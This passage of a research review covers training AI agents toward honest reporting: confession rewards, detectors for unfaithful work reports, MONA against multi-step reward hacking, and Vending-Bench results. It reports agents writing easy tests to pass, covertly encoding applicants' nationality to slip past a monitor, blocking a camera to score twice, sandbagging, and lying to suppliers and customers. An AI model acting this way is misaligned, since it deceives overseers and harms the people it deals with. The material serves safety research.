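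All the evidence in these tests was available as soon as the agent finished. A monitor that reads the record at that point can detect a lie about what has already happened, but not a crash that happens later.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, by Joglekar and colleagues. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps its original reward and earns another by admitting that it cheated.

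OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a percentage of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a higher percentage of its misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in half the cases, for example, the figure would be 8.8%.

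One experiment used a deliberately weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

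In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with another comparison of expected rewards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, a lie might again fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can then easily confirm it. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a lie. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model cheated, so developers could add confessions to ordinary training tasks.

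Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of this training. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, where before it might have said only that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, where the trained model seemed to confess less well, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying why it gave them.

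This is direct evidence that rewarding honesty in a report can make that report more honest. But users normally read the answer, not the confession, and OpenAI found that models sometimes admitted in the confession what they had hidden in the answer. OpenAI describes the method as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, so somebody still has to read the confession and act on it. Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, so the method would do little to reveal the empty-list bug, which the agent didn't know about.

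### Scoring each claim

Developers could also score the ordinary work report. Even a strong check of the work can't replace this. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Many of these claims accompanied work that passed its tests. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong branch, so the changes had not reached the user's pull request. It fixed this only after the user questioned the report. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version.

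Yang, He and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. The detector needs a detailed record, and developers don't always release one. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that of 24 automated research systems, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

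If a trainer used this detector on every report, the audit condition would be easy to meet. Suppose an unchallenged false claim scores 1 point and an honest admission scores 0. If the detector catches 87% of false claims, any score below about −0.15 for a caught one would deter them. This assumes that the detector works just as well on reports from a model that has trained against it.

False alarms also give agents a reason to claim less. The detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims, and the reports in the test averaged nearly six claims each. If errors were independent, a fully honest report of that length would have about a one in eight chance of at least one false alarm. Making fewer claims would lower that risk but replace overclaims with omissions.

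Yang, He and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the work and the report separately, and testing the report score on three accounts of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one too hedged to be useful. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get the full reporting score. They have not yet trained an agent on these scores, so nobody knows whether such training would improve an agent's reports or cause it to get less done.

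## Can longer horizons make deception worse?

An agent that gets credit for distant rewards has a reason to avoid distant harm, but also to influence the checks that decide those rewards. Suppose a coding agent writes tests at step 10 and must pass them at step 50. If training credits step 10 with the result at step 50, the agent can learn to write tests that its later code will easily pass. A longer optimization horizon therefore helps only if the final check is hard to fool, because it also gives the agent more steps in which to influence a weak check.

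*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough by itself. Overseers can easily miss it because each step may look harmless. For example, an agent might write a test that is easy but correct. The test becomes part of a trick only when the agent later writes code that passes it and does little else.

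### Training one action at a time

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" here means that training looks only one step ahead. The method works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The environment gives any immediate reward for that action.
3. An overseer, either a person or another model, predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and adds an approval score. The overseer does not observe what the action leads to.
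4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of those two numbers. Later rewards have no effect on it.

Without discounting, the credit for the first of T actions is

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA: r₁ + approval₁

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent first writes tests and then writes code. The reward for the code is the fraction of those tests it passes. Suppose the agent's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and the overseer slightly prefers the thorough set. With these invented figures, writing the tests gets the following credit.

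| Tests | Overseer's score | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests by 0.38 points, even though the overseer prefers the thorough ones. MONA favours the thorough ones by 0.02. If the overseer saw no difference and gave both sets 0.10, ordinary training would favour the easy tests by 0.40, while MONA would favour neither. MONA therefore removes the incentive even if the overseer doesn't detect the trick.

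### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran this coding experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten training runs per method. Their overseer checked whether the tests were valid and correct but ignored how much they covered. Ordinary training earned more measured reward, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

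In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

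MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, which meant that its agent was revealing applicants' nationality. Yet the average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It called a $5,000 loan small relative to a Welsh applicant's income, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

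The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third experiment used a game on a 4 × 4 grid with a limit of 50 steps. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. But each box pushed in earns 1 point, so the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. As the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often. In a follow-up, they applied MONA training to an agent that already blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so.

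In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the first two rows of the next table from the original project's released data and the third from a new pilot experiment.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Ordinary training doesn't always find the trick. Farquhar and colleagues report that it did so in two of three runs with a neural network.

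### What MONA gives up

The ideal approval in that table came from a program that already knew how to play the game properly. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples, which are closer to what a developer would have. The best agent trained with them never cheated, but it rarely did the task either. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence of safety. The result is also weak evidence that learned approval can't work, because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

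Even with a competent overseer, MONA can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. The researchers proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

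MONA also excludes the most direct use of damage signals, because approval must not depend on an action's actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary the score that a fixed copy of the model earned by acting on it. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through its tone, even though training still optimized over only one step.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues consider predictions a safer source of feedback for very capable systems than the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues propose. But the loan outcomes themselves rewarded the use of nationality, so the experiment shows only that hindsight is dangerous when the outcome score is wrong. Hindsight may still help when the outcome is accurate, such as a crash on an empty list, because an overseer who relies on prediction and forgets about empty lists will approve the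 faulty patch.

MONA also does not prevent ordinary overclaims. An agent that reviewed 25 files can claim in its closing message, which is a single action, to have reviewed 40. If the overseer believes the claim, the agent earns more approval than it would for an honest message. MONA removes only the incentive to prepare for the claim, for example by writing a misleading log at step 10 to support a false report at step 50.

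### When the means become the goal

Approving promising steps can also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that mix what a person wants with what the person expects to lead to it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may serve the second person more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

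Their main example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. When it succeeds, it moves to the means state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the end state, where it earns a large reward before returning to the waiting state. If the probability is 1% and the large reward is 100 points, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

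Reaching the means saves an average of 100 more steps of waiting. At 0.97 points per step, that is worth 97.06 points. Suppose a judge's reward is 95% true reward and 5% this expected future value.

| State | True reward | Future value, compared with waiting | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

An agent that completes the cycle gets (3.90 + 99.95)/102, or about 1.02 points per step, from the judge, while an agent that stays at the means forever gets 3.90 per step. Training on the judge's reward over a long horizon therefore leads to the worst possible behaviour, which loses a point at every step. In this example, a mixture of just over 2% is enough to cause this.

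Marklund and colleagues also explain how such mixtures arise in RLHF. When people choose between two short pieces of behaviour, they consider what is likely to happen next as well as what happened in each piece, but developers often assume they consider only what happened. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the data are plentiful and cover all the states, the learned reward is the future value itself, with no true reward separated out.

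The proof that a small mixture is enough covers only the three-state example. According to the paper, other tasks should be vulnerable if the agent can't reach the real goal often but can keep returning to a promising state worth little in itself. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Progress reports could create the same conditions, because an agent can finish a task only once but can report many times that it is nearly finished.

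### Does MONA's approval have the same fault?

MONA deliberately adds expected future value to the reward, and in much larger amounts than 5%. The best reply is that it never adds up approval over time. It only compares the actions available at the current step. At the means, an ideal overseer would produce these totals:

Move on: −1 + 99.03 = 98.03

Stay: −1 + 97.06 = 96.06

The agent trained with MONA moves on, although staying also gets high approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the true future value under the best policy, MONA learns a policy that is best for the original task.

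The reply depends on keeping the optimization horizon short. If training added up approval over three steps, staying once before moving on would earn a total of 294.09, compared with 199.00 for moving on immediately. An agent that repeated this calculation at every step would never move on. Heath's formula for MONA adds up approval this way when the horizon is longer than one step. For longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues propose a formula that avoids the problem by counting approval only once, at the end.

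The reply also depends on accurate approval. The two totals above differ by less than 2 points, so an overseer who overrated staying by about 2% would reverse the choice. Another possible remedy is to reward only the improvement an action brings. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues showing that this method preserves the best policy when the estimates are exact, but that learned approximations performed poorly in several tests.

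### A year of business, scored on the closing balance

Vending-Bench 2 scores models only on their closing balance. Its developer, Andon Labs, has repeatedly found that models mislead the simulated people they deal with in the test. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how three recent models treated suppliers. The balances are averages of six runs in which each model worked alone.

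| Model | Closing balance | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

Earlier models did similar things. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier, saying that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, which relays Andon Labs' findings.

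A later check on profit would not expose any of this, because the unpaid refund is part of the profit. Suppose a developer trained on the closing balance, and two rollouts differed only in a $100 discount that one agent got by inventing a quote. If the advantage were the balance minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, the dishonest rollout would get +50 and the honest one −50. Extending the simulation to ten years would change this only if the supplier found out and stopped dealing with the agent, and even then training would discourage only the lies that the supplier discovered.

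These runs tested finished models, so they don't show that training on distant profits made the models dishonest. The instructions also encouraged ruthlessness. According to a news story carried by Radio Royal, they told the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. A model may also treat the test as a game if it infers that the test probably affects no real people.

A distant score doesn't always lead to deception, either. Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up these deceptive tactics, though it also earned less. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes the model's restraint more to fear of bad consequences than to ethics. The model once declined to fix prices because that was "risky and probably against the rules". Such a model might behave differently if it were confident that nobody would check.

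### What waiting costs

Waiting for real outcomes also slows training. With a 30-day wait before every update, even the 40 updates in Li, Wang and colleagues' short audit experiments would take more than three years.

The trainer could keep updating the model in the meantime, but the feedback would then concern an older version. At one update every ten minutes, a result that arrives after 30 days is about a model from 4,320 updates ago. The current model may no longer make the same mistakes, or may make new ones. Algorithms can partly correct for this by weighting each old rollout by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the old model was. These weights become unstable for long rollouts. If the current model is 1% more likely to write each of 500 tokens, the weight for the whole text is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, about 145. Trainers usually cap the weights, which keeps learning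 stable but makes the correction less accurate.

Late outcomes can still teach an overseer what to look for. From the crash on an empty list, it can learn that similar patches need a test with an empty list, whichever version of the model wrote the patch that crashed. Developers might therefore be able to combine MONA with damage signals. However, if they kept retraining the overseer on the outcomes of the agent's own actions, its approval would again depend on those outcomes, and the agent could again benefit from manipulating them.

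Simulating future outcomes avoids the wait for them but introduces errors. Farquhar and colleagues see one advantage in an incomplete simulator, because an agent can't learn to exploit features of the world that the simulator lacks. But the agent also can't learn to avoid causing harm through those features, and it may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Longer simulations give such mistakes more time to build up. If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being accurate, the whole simulation has about a 61% chance of being accurate after 50 steps and a 13% chance after 200. Liang and colleagues proved that more hindsight reduces the error from consequences the evaluator never sees, but their proof doesn't account for errors in the simulation itself. The best length for a simulation depends on how quickly its errors accumulate, which developers can measure only by comparing some simulated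 futures with real ones.
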